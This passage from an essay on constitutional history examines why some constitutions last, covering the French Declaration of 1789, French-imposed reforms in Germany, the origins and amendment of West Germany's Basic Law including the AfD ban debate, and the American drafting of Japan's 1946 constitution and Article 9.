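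The Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen has had a much less continuous history. The Assembly adopted it in August 1789 and placed it at the head of the constitution of 1791. It offered little protection against the legislature because it let ordinary laws set the limits of many rights, a weakness Elster discusses using Jeremy Bentham's criticisms. The deputies also distrusted judges, and in 1790 they forbade the courts to interfere with laws. For most of the next two centuries, the Declaration inspired politicians, but citizens could not use it to overturn a statute.

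That changed in 1971. The preamble to the *Constitution du 4 octobre 1958*, still in force, proclaims the French people's attachment to the rights in the Declaration of 1789, but its drafters did not mean this to bind Parliament. In July 1971 the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws, used the preamble to strike down a bill that would have let officials delay the registration of new associations. The decision made both the preamble and the Declaration binding. The Declaration does not mention freedom of association, so the council relied on a different part of the preamble and on a law of 1901. In 1973 it struck down a tax provision for breaching the Declaration's guarantee of equality.

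The deputies of 1789 deserve only some of the credit for the Declaration's present force as the oldest part of French constitutional law. They wrote a text that later generations admired enough to revive, but its legal effect depended on judges in the 1970s, who did something the deputies had tried to prevent.

All three lasting changes date from before the constitution of 1791, and none of them depended on the king, the single chamber or the amendment rule. A revolution can therefore change property, administration and law for good even if its constitutions fail. These changes were not entirely separate from the constitution, since the assembly that abolished feudal dues also wrote the constitution and saw both as parts of one task.

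### Did the reforms work where French armies imposed them?

Germany offers a better test of the Revolution's reforms than France does, because French armies imposed them on some German territories and not others. The occupiers abolished guilds and the remaining feudal obligations and introduced a civil code with equality before the law. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson (2011) studied how the two groups of territories developed afterwards. They argue that the French chose territories for military and ideological reasons, not for their economic promise.

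The study compared 19 German territories, eight of which France had ruled for between 3 and 19 years. Its main measure of prosperity was the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. The figures below are averages for the 13 territories west of the Elbe, which are the most alike.

| Year | Occupied territories | Other territories | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 0.4 |
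| 1800 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0% | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| 1900 | 43.6% | 35.6% | 8.0 |

In their main estimate, each year of French rule was associated with an urban share of the population 0.63 percentage points higher by 1900, or about 12 points higher for a territory under French rule for 19 years. They also found faster urban growth in territories where the reforms had been in force longer. They suggest that the benefits appeared only after 1850 because open markets and equal laws mattered most once industry arrived.

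They found no sign that the reforms did harm, but the positive effects were statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The table gives another reason for caution, because a good part of the gap had already opened by 1800, when even the Rhineland had been under firm French control for only about five years.

Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, object that many of the reform dates are wrong, and they correct 31 of the 57. On their dates, by 1850 the reforms had been in force for an average of about 33 years in the occupied territories and 29 in the others west of the Elbe, compared with 32 and 16 in the original figures. They think coal explains the growth better. They also stress that French rule was brief, saying that only 5% of Germans lived under it for more than six years, but the population figures in their own table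 give about 14%.

In *Can Institutional Transplants Work?* (2021), Edwards re-estimated the original results using a method better suited to so few territories. He found that the effect by 1900 of each year of French rule could lie between −1.73 and 2.18 percentage points. For 19 years of rule, that means anything from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 41, so the data cannot show whether the effect was positive or negative.

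He also examined more detailed records from 447 Prussian counties. The west of Prussia was ahead of the east before the French came, and the Rhineland had a mechanised spinning mill by 1784. Once he allowed for such regional differences, he found no benefit from French rule. This is better evidence than the comparison of 19 territories. But the French controlled all but one of the Rhineland's 68 counties and every county in Westphalia, so allowing for regional differences may also remove some of the effect of the reforms.

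The economic benefit is therefore unproven, but the German cases are more informative about how long imposed reforms last. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers returned after Napoleon's defeat and reversed most of the changes. Most of the Rhineland passed to Prussia, which was already carrying out its own reforms. Acemoglu and colleagues recount that a new elite in the Rhineland, which owed its position to the French reforms, fought to keep the civil and commercial codes. The French civil code remained in force there until a common German code replaced it in 1900.

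## How did West Germany's provisional Basic Law become permanent?

In 1948 foreign armies again controlled the Rhineland, along with the rest of Germany. This time the Western occupiers wanted Germans to write the new rules themselves. The Germans who wrote the Basic Law (*Grundgesetz*) meant it to last only until reunification, but it is now 77 years old and covers the whole country.

### What the Allies required and what Germans decided

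By the summer of 1948 the United States, Britain and France had given up on governing Germany jointly with the Soviet Union, which was blockading West Berlin. On 1 July their military governors met the premiers of the eleven West German states and gave them three papers, the Frankfurt Documents. In the first, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Authorization for Convocation of a Constituent Assembly in the Trizone*, the governors told the premiers to convene a constituent assembly by 1 September to write a democratic constitution of "federal type" that guaranteed individual rights. Under the third, the Allies would direct foreign relations, any amendment would need their approval, and they would take back full control in an emergency that threatened security.

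The premiers wanted a working government but feared that a West German constitution would make the division of the country permanent. Their reply, *The “Koblenz Decisions” of the West German Minister Presidents (July 10, 1948)*, postponed a constitution "until a solution for all of Germany is possible". They proposed that a Parliamentary Council write a "basic law" instead, and left out the referendum the Allies had asked for. The Americans and British objected at first, but the premiers largely got their way.

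Normative Orders' *Die Frankfurter Dokumente* (2024) explains that leaving ratification to the state parliaments was another way to show that the text was provisional. Politicians also feared a public fight over it. The article suggests they may have worried too much, because about 95% of respondents to a survey that summer preferred a free West Germany to communist rule. But that was an easy choice, so the survey is poor evidence of how people would have voted on a particular text.

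In August the premiers sent a committee of experts to Herrenchiemsee, an island in a Bavarian lake, where the experts wrote a nearly complete draft in two weeks. The draft already banned amendments that would abolish the free and democratic order. The Parliamentary Council met in Bonn from September, with Konrad Adenauer as its president. The Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats had 27 of its 65 voting members each, so neither could dictate the result.

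The Allies intervened most over money. In March 1949 the governors complained that the draft gave the central government too much control over taxes. The Social Democrats refused to weaken the central government much further, and the Allied foreign ministers, meeting in Washington in April, accepted a compromise. The ministers also agreed on the Occupation Statute, the final list of powers the Allies would keep. A memorandum in the British Cabinet's *Germany* (1949) includes the statute as an annex.

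| Matter | What the Allies proposed in July 1948 | What the Germans did |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the text | A democratic constitution | A basic law to serve until reunification |
| Form of government | Federal, with adequate central authority | Federal, with an upper house (the Bundesrat) made up of state governments |
| Individual rights | Guarantees, with no list | A list at the head of the text, binding on legislators |
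| Ratification | Referendums, with two-thirds of the states enough | Votes in the state parliaments, with two-thirds enough |
| Later amendments | Approval by two-thirds of the states and by the Allies | Two-thirds of each house of parliament, and Allied approval in the early years |

The council passed the Basic Law by 53 votes to 12 on 8 May 1949, four years to the day after Germany's surrender. The two communists voted no, as did most of the Bavarian conservatives, who wanted stronger states. The governors approved it on 12 May. Bavaria's parliament rejected it but, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Frankfurt Documents*, recognised that it would apply there. The Basic Law took effect on 23 May. Few Germans were excited about it, and in a poll that spring about 40% said they did not care what the constitution would be like.

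The occupiers set the outline and vetoed some details, but German politicians and lawyers wrote the text. The Basic Law is therefore a weaker test of imposed rules than one might assume from the occupation alone.

### Guarding against a second Weimar

The Basic Law's most famous safeguards came from people who had watched the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, collapse. The Frankfurt Documents did not require these safeguards. In July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists together won more than half the seats in parliament. They could bring down any chancellor but would never agree on a new one, and chancellors governed by presidential emergency decree instead of through parliament. In March 1933, with communist deputies under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers in the hall, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own. The act got the two-thirds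 majority that a constitutional amendment required, and the Weimar constitution put no clear limit on what such a majority could change.

The constructive vote of no confidence deals with the first problem. The Bundestag, the lower house, can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of all its members, so parties that agree only on opposing the chancellor can no longer leave the country without a government. The Bundestag has tried this twice. In 1972 Rainer Barzel fell two votes short of replacing Willy Brandt, and in 1982 Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt. A chancellor who stays in office under this rule may still lack the votes to pass a budget. The chancellor can then call a confidence vote, lose it and ask the president for an early election, as Olaf Scholz did in December 2024.

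Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer in exile, thought democracies should restrict people who use democratic freedoms to destroy democracy. In 1937 he called this "militant democracy", and the power to ban parties follows from it. Article 21 of the Basic Law allows bans on parties that seek to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", or to endanger the state's existence. According to Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, the federal government, the Bundestag or the Bundesrat can apply for a ban. Only the Constitutional Court can impose one, and six of the eight judges hearing the case must agree. A banned party must dissolve, and its members lose their seats in parliament.

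The Constitutional Court opened in 1951. Each house of parliament elects half of its sixteen judges by a two-thirds majority, so a government normally needs some opposition support for a candidate. The court can strike down laws, and anyone who thinks the state has violated their basic rights can file a complaint with it, usually after trying the other courts. Unlike the French deputies of 1789, the Germans of 1949 made basic rights binding on the legislature and gave judges the power to enforce them.

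Article 79 sets the rules for amendment. Two-thirds of each house must agree, and an amendment must change the wording of the text. (Weimar parliaments had often overridden the constitution without altering a word of it.) Its third paragraph, Article 79(3), then puts some matters out of reach altogether. No amendment may affect:

- the principles in Article 1, which declares human dignity inviolable
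- the principles in Article 20, which makes Germany a democratic and social federal state under the rule of law
- the division of the country into states, or their part in making federal law.

Article 79(3) protects the principles in Articles 1 and 20, but not the rights in the articles between them. Parliament can narrow those rights, and in 1993 it sharply restricted the right to asylum. The Constitutional Court decides whether an amendment goes too far, and it has never struck one down. It came close in 1970, when it upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that let the authorities tap telephones without telling the target or allowing an appeal to the courts. The dissenters argued that the amendment violated the protected principles. Most German lawyers think parliament cannot escape these limits by repealing Article 79(3) first, though the text doesn't say so.

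The unamendable clause in Article 79(3) would hardly have stopped Hitler in 1933, because a government that could arrest deputies could also have arrested judges. But the Enabling Act's apparent legality made it easier for officials and judges to go along with the dictatorship, and Article 79(3) would deny a future dictator that appearance of legality. In terms of the theory of self-enforcement, it gives officials a clear signal for when to refuse orders, although it can't make them refuse.

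### How a stopgap gained authority

The new court soon used its power to ban parties. The Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazis, won 11% of the vote in Lower Saxony in 1951 and was growing when the court banned it in October 1952. The government also applied to ban the Communist Party in 1951, but the court didn't grant the ban until August 1956, when the party had already dropped to 2.2% in a federal election. That ban mostly punished a party that was already failing, and prosecutors then brought cases against thousands of communists.

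The Lüth judgment of January 1958 probably did more for the Basic Law's authority. Erich Lüth, who ran Hamburg's press office, had called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, the director of the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. A Hamburg court ordered him to stop because it found that he was deliberately harming the film companies' business. The Constitutional Court overturned the order. It held that the basic rights set up an order of values that affects all branches of law, so judges must consider free speech even in a dispute between private parties. Almost any lawsuit could now raise a constitutional question. ZDFheute's *75 Jahre Verfassungsgericht* (2026) lists rulings on assisted dying and climate protection among the court's most important.

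Politicians also obeyed the court when it ruled against them. In 1961 the court blocked Adenauer's plan for a federal television channel because broadcasting was a matter for the states. Adenauer, whose party had an absolute majority in the Bundestag, told the chamber that his cabinet unanimously considered the ruling wrong, but he complied with it.

West Germany's economy grew by about 8% a year in the 1950s, and unemployment almost disappeared. Support for the political system came later. When the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba asked people in 1959 what made them proud of their country, only 7% of West Germans mentioned its political institutions, compared with 85% of Americans. About a third of West Germans mentioned the economy. By the late 1980s, in a differently worded survey, roughly half of West Germans chose the Basic Law as a source of pride. This order suggests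 that prosperity helped win people over to the constitution, though a younger generation was also replacing the one that had grown up under the Nazis.

West Germany joined NATO in 1955, and the occupation formally ended, but American, British and French troops stayed. They protected the country from invasion and made a coup less plausible. The alliance also led parliament to amend the Basic Law in 1954 and 1956 to create an army, which the 1949 text had not provided for.

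### Accession in 1990

The drafters had included two ways to end the provisional period. Article 23 named the states where the Basic Law applied for the time being and allowed other parts of Germany to accede. The Saarland, which France had controlled after the war, joined under Article 23 in 1957. Article 146 provided that the Basic Law would expire on the day a constitution freely adopted by the German people took effect.

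East Germany held its first free election in March 1990, four months after the Berlin Wall opened. An alliance led by the Christian Democrats promised quick accession and won 48% of the vote. Reformers had drafted a new constitution for East Germany that spring, but the new parliament declined to take it up. In August, parliament voted by 294 to 62 to accede to the Federal Republic, and on 3 October the Basic Law took effect in the East. The unification treaty deleted the old Article 23, since no part of Germany remained to join. It kept Article 146 in revised form.

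The philosopher Jürgen Habermas was among those who wanted Germans to adopt a new constitution under Article 146. East Germans were about to live under rules they had no part in writing, and West Germans had never voted on those rules either. The founders had called the Basic Law provisional because a full constitution needed the participation of the whole nation. A joint constitution could also have given easterners some share in the new state beyond receiving West Germany's currency and laws.

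Supporters of accession replied that there was no time for a constituent assembly. About 2,000 East Germans a day were moving west early in 1990, and nobody knew how long Mikhail Gorbachev would remain in power and willing to agree to reunification. Supporters also argued that an assembly would open to renegotiation protections that had worked for forty years, and that East Germans had just given most of their votes to parties that favoured accession.

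These were good reasons to accede in 1990, but they don't explain why Germans never voted on the constitution afterwards. The unification treaty recommended that parliament consider holding such a vote. Instead, a joint commission of the two houses proposed modest amendments, including on environmental protection and equality for women, which parliament passed in 1994. By then the parties that had governed under the Basic Law had little to gain from reopening it. The election of March 1990 is strong evidence that East Germans wanted to join quickly, but much weaker evidence that they didn't want to discuss the constitution later.

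Article 146 may also offer a lawful way around Article 79(3). If Sieyès was right that no constitution can bind the nation, Germans could use Article 146 to adopt a constitution without the core principles that Article 79(3) protects. In its 2009 judgment on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, the Constitutional Court left open whether those principles would bind the people even when adopting a new constitution.

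### Heavy amendment around a fixed core

By March 2025 parliament had passed 69 laws amending the Basic Law, almost one a year, roughly doubling its length. Germany's amendment procedure ranks among the harder ones, so such frequent amendment supports Ginsburg and Melton's view that amendment culture matters more than formal rules.

In December 2024 the two houses amended the Basic Law to protect the Constitutional Court. Ordinary law had set most of the rules for the court, so a simple majority in the Bundestag could have added judges or cut their terms. Governing parties in Hungary and Poland had already used their majorities to weaken constitutional courts. The amendment fixed the number of judges at sixteen, their single term at twelve years and their retirement age at 68, and made the court's decisions binding on all other state bodies. It passed the Bundestag by 600 votes to 69. But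 ordinary law still sets the two-thirds majority required to elect judges, because the parties worried that a hostile minority could use an entrenched rule to block every appointment. The amendment instead allows for a law letting one house fill a vacancy if the other fails to.

In March 2025 parliament amended the "debt brake", a rule in the Basic Law since 2009 that limited the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of national output. The amendment exempted defence and some other security spending above 1% of output, gave the states limited room to borrow, and allowed a separate fund of €500 billion for infrastructure and climate protection.

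The amendment's timing was controversial. In the election of 23 February, the Left and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) together won more than a third of the seats in the new Bundestag, enough to block an amendment. The outgoing members therefore passed it on 18 March, by 513 votes to 207, a week before the new Bundestag met. The Constitutional Court refused to stop them because the old parliament kept its powers until the new one convened. The centre parties no longer have a two-thirds majority between them, so the Basic Law may be amended less often than in the past.

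### Should Germany ban the AfD?

The party that helped end that majority may become a test of militant democracy. The court has not banned a party since 1956. In 2003 it dropped a case against the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) because the security services had informants in the party's leadership. In 2017 it refused to ban the NPD, finding that the party wanted to abolish the democratic order but was too weak to have any prospect of success. Parliament then amended the Basic Law so that the court could cut off state funding for such a party.

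The AfD is clearly not too weak to ban. In September 2026 it won 43.8% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, where the state's domestic intelligence office classifies it as right-wing extremist, according to the news agency dpa's report *Merz* (2026). The dispute is therefore over its aims, what the evidence proves, and whether a ban would be wise. *Bundestagsabgeordnete drängen nach Gutachten auf AfD-Verbotsprüfung* (2026) reported in June that a legal opinion of about 1,500 pages from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group, had concluded that the party is unconstitutional. In August, at least 1,051 lawyers demanded immediate ban proceedings in an open letter, according to n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). They argued that the AfD's policies violate human dignity and democracy, both of which Article 79(3) protects.

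Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, thinks a ban on the AfD has no chance and that trying for one would be politically very unwise, according to n-tv's *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte* (2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz has also been sceptical, saying that the legal hurdle was very high and that a ban would not solve the problem the AfD's voters see. In a May 2026 poll reported by Correctiv, 47% of Germans opposed a ban and 38% supported one. In August, Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, and Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, called for proceedings against only the party's ethnic nationalist wing, focusing on four eastern branches.

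By early December none of the three bodies had applied for a ban on the AfD. In October, Deutschlandfunk's *Tausende bei Demos für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026) reported that supporters were looking to the Bundesrat, where the sociologist Gerald Knaus thought they were only three votes short. Bremen's interior senator, Eva Högl, wants to apply through the Bundesrat, according to *Högl will AfD-Verbotsantrag über Bundesrat stellen* (2026). But the state and federal interior ministers ended their December conference without a joint position, as news.de reported in *Hamburg*. Just before the state premiers met on 10 December, Rhineland-Palatinate's premier, Gordon Schnieder, called for a joint federal and state working group to examine a ban, according to *Schnieder will Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe zu AfD-Verbot* (2026).

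Under the NPD ruling, the court will not ban a party that is too small to be dangerous, but once a party is large enough, a ban would take away the representatives of millions of voters. Under the theory of self-enforcement, people who lose their route into parliament have less reason to accept the rules. Waiting to ban a party is also risky, because a party in government can appoint officials and see confidential material. Saxony-Anhalt could have an AfD interior minister at the interior ministers' conference by spring, according to dpa's *Bei der IMK steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum*.

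### Design, growth or Allied protection?

The Basic Law's anti-Weimar devices were rarely needed for most of its history, so they are a weak explanation for Germany's stability. After the early 1950s, hardly any members of the Bundestag wanted to abolish democracy, so no Weimar-style majority could form against a chancellor. The 5% threshold for winning seats, which helped to keep small parties out, comes from electoral law rather than the Basic Law. Parliament has never passed an amendment that the Federal Constitutional Court found to violate Article 79(3).

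Like West Germany, Austria and Italy recovered from dictatorship with strong growth and Western support. Austria, which the Allies occupied until 1955, restored its 1920 constitution, as amended in 1929. It had neither a constructive vote nor an unamendable clause, and it is still in force. Italy's constitution does forbid a return to monarchy, but its parliament can dismiss a government without choosing another. Italian democracy has survived, though the country has had nearly seventy governments since 1946. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2008), in *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue*, count both constitutions among those that lasted unusually well, although most constitutions written under occupation do not. The German devices were evidently not necessary for democracy to survive in post-war Western Europe, but the constructive vote may help explain why Germany has had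 only ten chancellors since 1949.

Foreign protection also explains only part of the Basic Law's permanence. East Germany had Soviet troops and its own constitution from 1949, but its rulers replaced that constitution in 1968 and rewrote much of the new one in 1974. The state collapsed within a year after the Soviet Union refused to defend it by force. West Germany's constitution outlasted the conditions in which it developed, surviving the end of the Cold War, the cost of reunification and unemployment above 11% in 2005. However, American troops never left, and European Union membership gave democracy another outside support.

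The founders fixed institutions most firmly. The Bundestag, the Bundesrat, the chancellorship and the federal system still work much as the founders planned, and the Constitutional Court has become more powerful than most of them expected. They fixed much less about wealth. The court ruled in 1954 that the Basic Law does not prescribe a particular economic system. The currency reform of June 1948, which wiped out most savings and left owners of land and factories much better off, came before the Parliamentary Council met. The founders' effect on values is harder to judge. Germans came to admire the Basic Law, but they were also growing richer, and defeat had discredited the alternative.

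The Bundestag elected in 2025 is a better test of the constructive vote of no confidence than any since the early 1950s. The AfD has 152 of the 630 seats. If Merz lost his majority, the AfD could join other parties in voting against his bills, but it could remove him only by helping to elect another chancellor.

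## How has a constitution drafted in a week by an occupying army gone unamended?

Japan's constitution is two years older than Germany's Basic Law and has never been amended. Staff of the American-led occupation wrote the first full draft in about a week in February 1946. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955, has always wanted to revise the constitution, and in late 2026 it was trying again.

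### A week in February 1946

Japan surrendered in August 1945 on terms that promised a government in line with the "freely expressed will of the Japanese people". Its leaders hoped to meet these terms by applying their existing constitution better. That constitution, granted by Emperor Meiji in 1889, made the emperor sovereign. In October 1945 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, told Prime Minister Kijuro Shidehara that Japan needed full constitutional reform.

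The Japanese government asked Joji Matsumoto, a professor of commercial law, to revise the constitution. His draft barely altered the old text and left the emperor sovereign (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2008, *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul*). On 1 February 1946 the newspaper Mainichi Shimbun published a leaked version. The rest of the press attacked it, and MacArthur decided to have his own staff write a constitution.

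MacArthur had little time. The Far Eastern Commission, a body of eleven Allied countries, was due to start work on 26 February and would limit his authority over constitutional reform. Some of its members wanted to try Emperor Hirohito as a war criminal, while MacArthur thought the occupation needed him. On the day of the leak, Courtney Whitney, the general who headed the occupation's Government Section, advised MacArthur that he could still revise the constitution if he acted before the commission made a decision on it. The National Diet Library considers that day a turning point in its notes on *Courtney Whitney's Memorandum Regarding Constitutional Reform, February 1, 1946*.

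MacArthur required that the emperor be head of state but answer to the people's will, that Japan renounce war, and that the feudal system end. On 4 February Whitney ordered his staff to start drafting in secret. Eight committees each drafted one part of the text under a steering committee, according to the National Diet Library's *GHQ Original Draft*. About two dozen Americans took part. Beate Sirota, a 22-year-old who had grown up in Tokyo, wrote the clauses on women's equality.

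MacArthur received the draft on 10 February and approved nearly all of it. But he struck out a provision barring later amendments from limiting the freedoms in the text, according to the National Diet Library's *GHQ Draft, February 13, 1946*. Japan's constitution therefore has no explicit counterpart to Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law.

On 13 February Whitney visited Matsumoto and the foreign minister, Shigeru Yoshida, who expected to discuss Matsumoto's draft. Whitney told them it was unacceptable and handed them the American one, in English. He said accepting it would help protect the emperor, and MacArthur was prepared to put it to the Japanese people himself if the cabinet refused. The cabinet gave way nine days later.

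### What Japanese officials and legislators changed

Both sides then hid the draft's origin. MacArthur wanted to tell the other Allies that the Japanese had written it, and the cabinet wanted to avoid the embarrassment of admitting that the Americans had. The occupation's censors kept the American role out of the newspapers.

Matsumoto tried to undo parts of the American draft when he translated it. His Japanese version left out the preamble and parliament's control over the law on the imperial household, and gave rights only to Japanese nationals. He had no time to translate it back into English before delivering it on 4 March, according to the National Diet Library's *Drafting the Constitution of Japan (March 2 Draft)*, so officials from both sides argued over it through the night. The Americans restored the preamble and parliament's control, but many of the constitution's rights still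 refer to nationals.

| Matter | Constitution of 1889 | American draft, February 1946 | Final text, November 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | The emperor | The people, with the emperor as a symbol | As in the American draft |
| Parliament | An elected house and a House of Peers | One elected chamber | Two elected chambers |
| Land | Private property, within the law | Ultimate ownership by the state | Private property, within the law |
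| Armed forces | Under the emperor's command | None | None, but with wording that later governments read narrowly |
| Amendment | The emperor proposes, and two-thirds of each house agree | Two-thirds of parliament and a referendum | Two-thirds of each house and a referendum |

The Japanese negotiators saw the clause on land as communist and had it removed. They also won a second legislative chamber. Both changes brought the text closer to the American constitution, so the occupiers were evidently not trying to copy their own system.

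Japan held an election in April 1946, the first in which women could vote, but few candidates discussed the constitution. The Diet, Japan's parliament, debated it through the summer and added a right to a minimum standard of living. The lower house gave its final approval on 7 October by 342 votes to five, according to Nuremberg.media's *Japans House of Representatives Adopts Post War Constitution* (2021).

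Because the Diet followed the old amendment procedure, the emperor formally proposed the change that ended his own sovereignty. The lawyer Toshiyoshi Miyazawa argued that this was legal because sovereignty had already passed to the people in August 1945, when Japan accepted the Allied terms. His argument cleverly avoids the founding paradox, but the Japanese people had done nothing that month to claim sovereignty.

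The Far Eastern Commission accused MacArthur of overstepping his authority, according to the National Diet Library's *Far Eastern Commission Request for Consultation on Japanese Constitution*. In April 1946 it asked him to send a staff member to Washington for consultations, but he refused. The commission later secured Japan a chance to review the constitution after its first year in force, but Japanese governments never used it.

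### Who proposed Article 9?

Article 9 renounces war and the use of force to settle international disputes. Its second paragraph bars Japan from ever keeping an army, navy, air force or any other "war potential".

MacArthur said that Shidehara had suggested a peace clause a few days before MacArthur wrote his three requirements, and Shidehara also said the idea was his. If they were right, the most famous clause of an imposed constitution was partly a Japanese proposal. But on 6 February Whitney told MacArthur that Shidehara's cabinet had been arguing over provisions on armed forces, according to the National Diet Library's *Whitney's Memorandum Regarding the Japanese Government's Proposed Revisions, February 6, 1946*. The cabinet would hardly have needed such provisions if Shidehara had just proposed abolishing the armed forces, unless he had kept the idea from his ministers.

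Both men also had motives for telling the story. By the time MacArthur told it in public, the United States wanted Japan to rearm, and he had reason to share responsibility for a clause that stood in the way. Shidehara would not have wanted to be remembered as the prime minister who accepted the clause under pressure. They may have agreed that Japan should renounce war, and MacArthur may have added the ban on armed forces afterwards. They met alone, so historians are unlikely to settle the matter.

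Others then weakened the clause. In MacArthur's note, which the blog gauss0 reproduces, Japan was to give up war "even for preserving its own security". Charles Kades, who ran the steering committee, cut those words because he thought every country had a right to defend itself. In the Diet, a committee under Hitoshi Ashida added a phrase that ties the ban on armed forces to the aim of the clause's first paragraph, and some lawyers have since argued from it that the ban covers only forces for aggression. The Far Eastern Commission noticed this possible reading at the time and insisted on another clause, which requires ministers to be civilians.

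### Why it should have failed

Constitutions written under military occupation are usually short-lived. Elkins and colleagues identified 107 military occupations, 26 of which produced at least one new constitution. They count 42 such constitutions, including some from the three years after the occupiers left. These had a life expectancy of about 13 years, compared with 17 for all constitutions. In a later essay, Elkins and colleagues put it at five years, excluding the time under occupation. They also say that half of the constitutions that outlasted the occupation were replaced within two years, but judging by their list of cases, the share seems closer to a third.

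Their explanation is that an outside enforcer leaves citizens without practice in defending the rules. If people expect the occupier to punish a government that breaks the constitution, they have little reason to risk doing so themselves. When the occupier leaves, politicians expect no resistance if they break the rules. Cuba's 1902 constitution, for example, gave the United States the right to intervene if Cuban institutions failed, and rival factions refused to compromise because each hoped to bring the Americans in on its own side.

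These averages are only a rough guide to what one should have expected in Japan. Seven of the 42 constitutions come from Afghanistan, and the Soviet Union or Russia was the main occupier for fourteen. Many of these constitutions belonged to governments that never held a free election. West Germany's Basic Law, one of the most durable constitutions written under occupation, is not on the list.

The lack of amendments also looks like a warning sign. In *The Anomalous Life of the Japanese Constitution*, McElwain (2017) reports that constitutions that were never amended lasted a median of three years, compared with 22 years for those amended at least once. But a constitution that lasts longer has more time to be amended, so the comparison exaggerates how much amendment helps.

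### Why nobody has amended it

Elkins and colleagues think the constitution survived because it became self-enforcing, as each side had something in it to protect. The left wanted Article 9 as protection against a return of militarism. The right cared most about the throne, and knew in 1946 that if Japan rejected the draft, the Allies might impose something worse and even hang the emperor. From 1955 the Socialists usually held enough seats to block any amendment to Article 9 but far too few to abolish the monarchy. Each side could therefore keep what it valued, and would have put that at risk by reopening the whole bargain. By contrast, the Iraqi constitution of 2005 left the question of oil until after an election that the Shia were sure to win, which gave the Sunnis little reason to defend the text.

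The bargain explains the left's behaviour better than the right's. The LDP could have sought to change Article 9 without reopening the whole text, but it lacked the votes.

Citizens were also less passive than the theory predicts. In 1960 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi pushed a revised security treaty with the United States through the Diet while the opposition was absent. Huge protests followed, and Kishi resigned. Elkins and colleagues regard this as the public enforcing the constitution. The enforcement was at most partial, because the treaty the protesters opposed stayed in force.

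The Socialists collapsed in the 1990s, and in 2008 Elkins and colleagues expected an amendment within a few years, but none has passed. Parties open to revision held two-thirds of the seats in both houses from 2016 to 2019 and again from 2022 to 2024, yet they could not agree on a text. So the old balance between left and right cannot be the whole explanation.

Another explanation is that the new constitution resembled the old one, so Japanese people found it familiar. When Elkins and colleagues compared the new constitution's list of rights with those of 63 constitutions in force in or before 1946, the Meiji constitution was the closest match and the American one came sixth. But on a broader measure covering 112 topics, the Meiji constitution was only the eighth closest. The two Japanese texts either both covered a topic or both left it out in 81% of cases, which is average for a constitution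 and its predecessor. The measure also doesn't capture what the texts say on each topic, and on sovereignty they are opposites. Familiarity may have helped, but it can't explain why Japan is so unusual.

McElwain thinks the main reason is that the constitution is short and leaves a great deal to ordinary law. It has just under 5,000 words in English, while the average constitution today has 21,000. It covers 17 of 26 common rights, a high share for its time, but only 11 of 30 common features of political institutions. In other countries, about three-quarters of first amendments to constitutions concern institutions. Japan's constitution leaves the electoral system to statute, so the Diet could replace the method of electing the lower house in 1994 by passing a bill. The Diet revised the main election law 54 times between 1950 and 2017. In Germany, by contrast, many changes to the powers of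 the federal government and the states have required an amendment.

This explains well why there have been no routine amendments, but it is less helpful in explaining why Article 9 is unchanged, since that article is specific and the LDP has wanted to change it all along.

Under Article 96, two-thirds of all members of each house must propose an amendment, and a majority of voters must approve it in a referendum. McElwain doubts that this procedure is the main obstacle, because 76% of current constitutions require approval by two-thirds of the legislature, and countries with that rule amend theirs about once every nine years. However, he had no consistent data on referendums, and many of those countries do not require one. The Diet did not pass a law on how to hold a constitutional referendum until 2007.

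A referendum is also risky for the government. In *権力者が改憲に前のめりの奇妙な風景* (2023), the constitutional scholar Asaho Mizushima discusses newspaper polls from May 2023. In the Yomiuri's poll, 61% favoured amending the constitution, and in the Asahi's, 52% thought it needed changing. But 55% of the Asahi's respondents also saw no need to hurry the debate in the Diet. Mizushima objects that such general questions mean little, because people's answers depend on which article they have in mind. So most people could easily favour amending the constitution while no particular amendment has majority support.

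Growth, peace and American protection also helped. Japan has had no invasion or economic collapse since the war to force it to reconsider the constitution. American troops stayed after the occupation ended in 1952, so Japanese governments could keep Article 9 at little risk.

### Rearmament without amendment

Governments also had less need to change Article 9 because they could reinterpret it. When the Korean War began in 1950, MacArthur himself ordered Japan to create a police reserve of 75,000 men. In 1954 this became part of the Self-Defence Forces, which have an army, a navy and an air force in all but name. The government argued that Article 9 left Japan its right of self-defence, and that the minimum force needed for this was not "war potential". A district court found the forces unconstitutional in 1973, but a higher court overturned the ruling. The Supreme Court has never decided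 the question.

In practice, the limits on the forces came mostly from government lawyers in the Cabinet Legislation Bureau. From 1972 until 2014, the government's official view was that Japan could use force only if Japan itself was attacked, so it could not fight to defend an ally. In 2013 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe broke with custom by choosing as head of the bureau a diplomat who favoured changing this view. In July 2014 his cabinet decided that Japan could also use force when an attack on a close partner threatened Japan's survival and no other means would work, provided it used no more force than necessary. The Diet passed laws to put this into effect in September 2015, despite large protests. Three constitutional scholars, including the one invited by the LDP, had told a Diet committee that the bills were unconstitutional.

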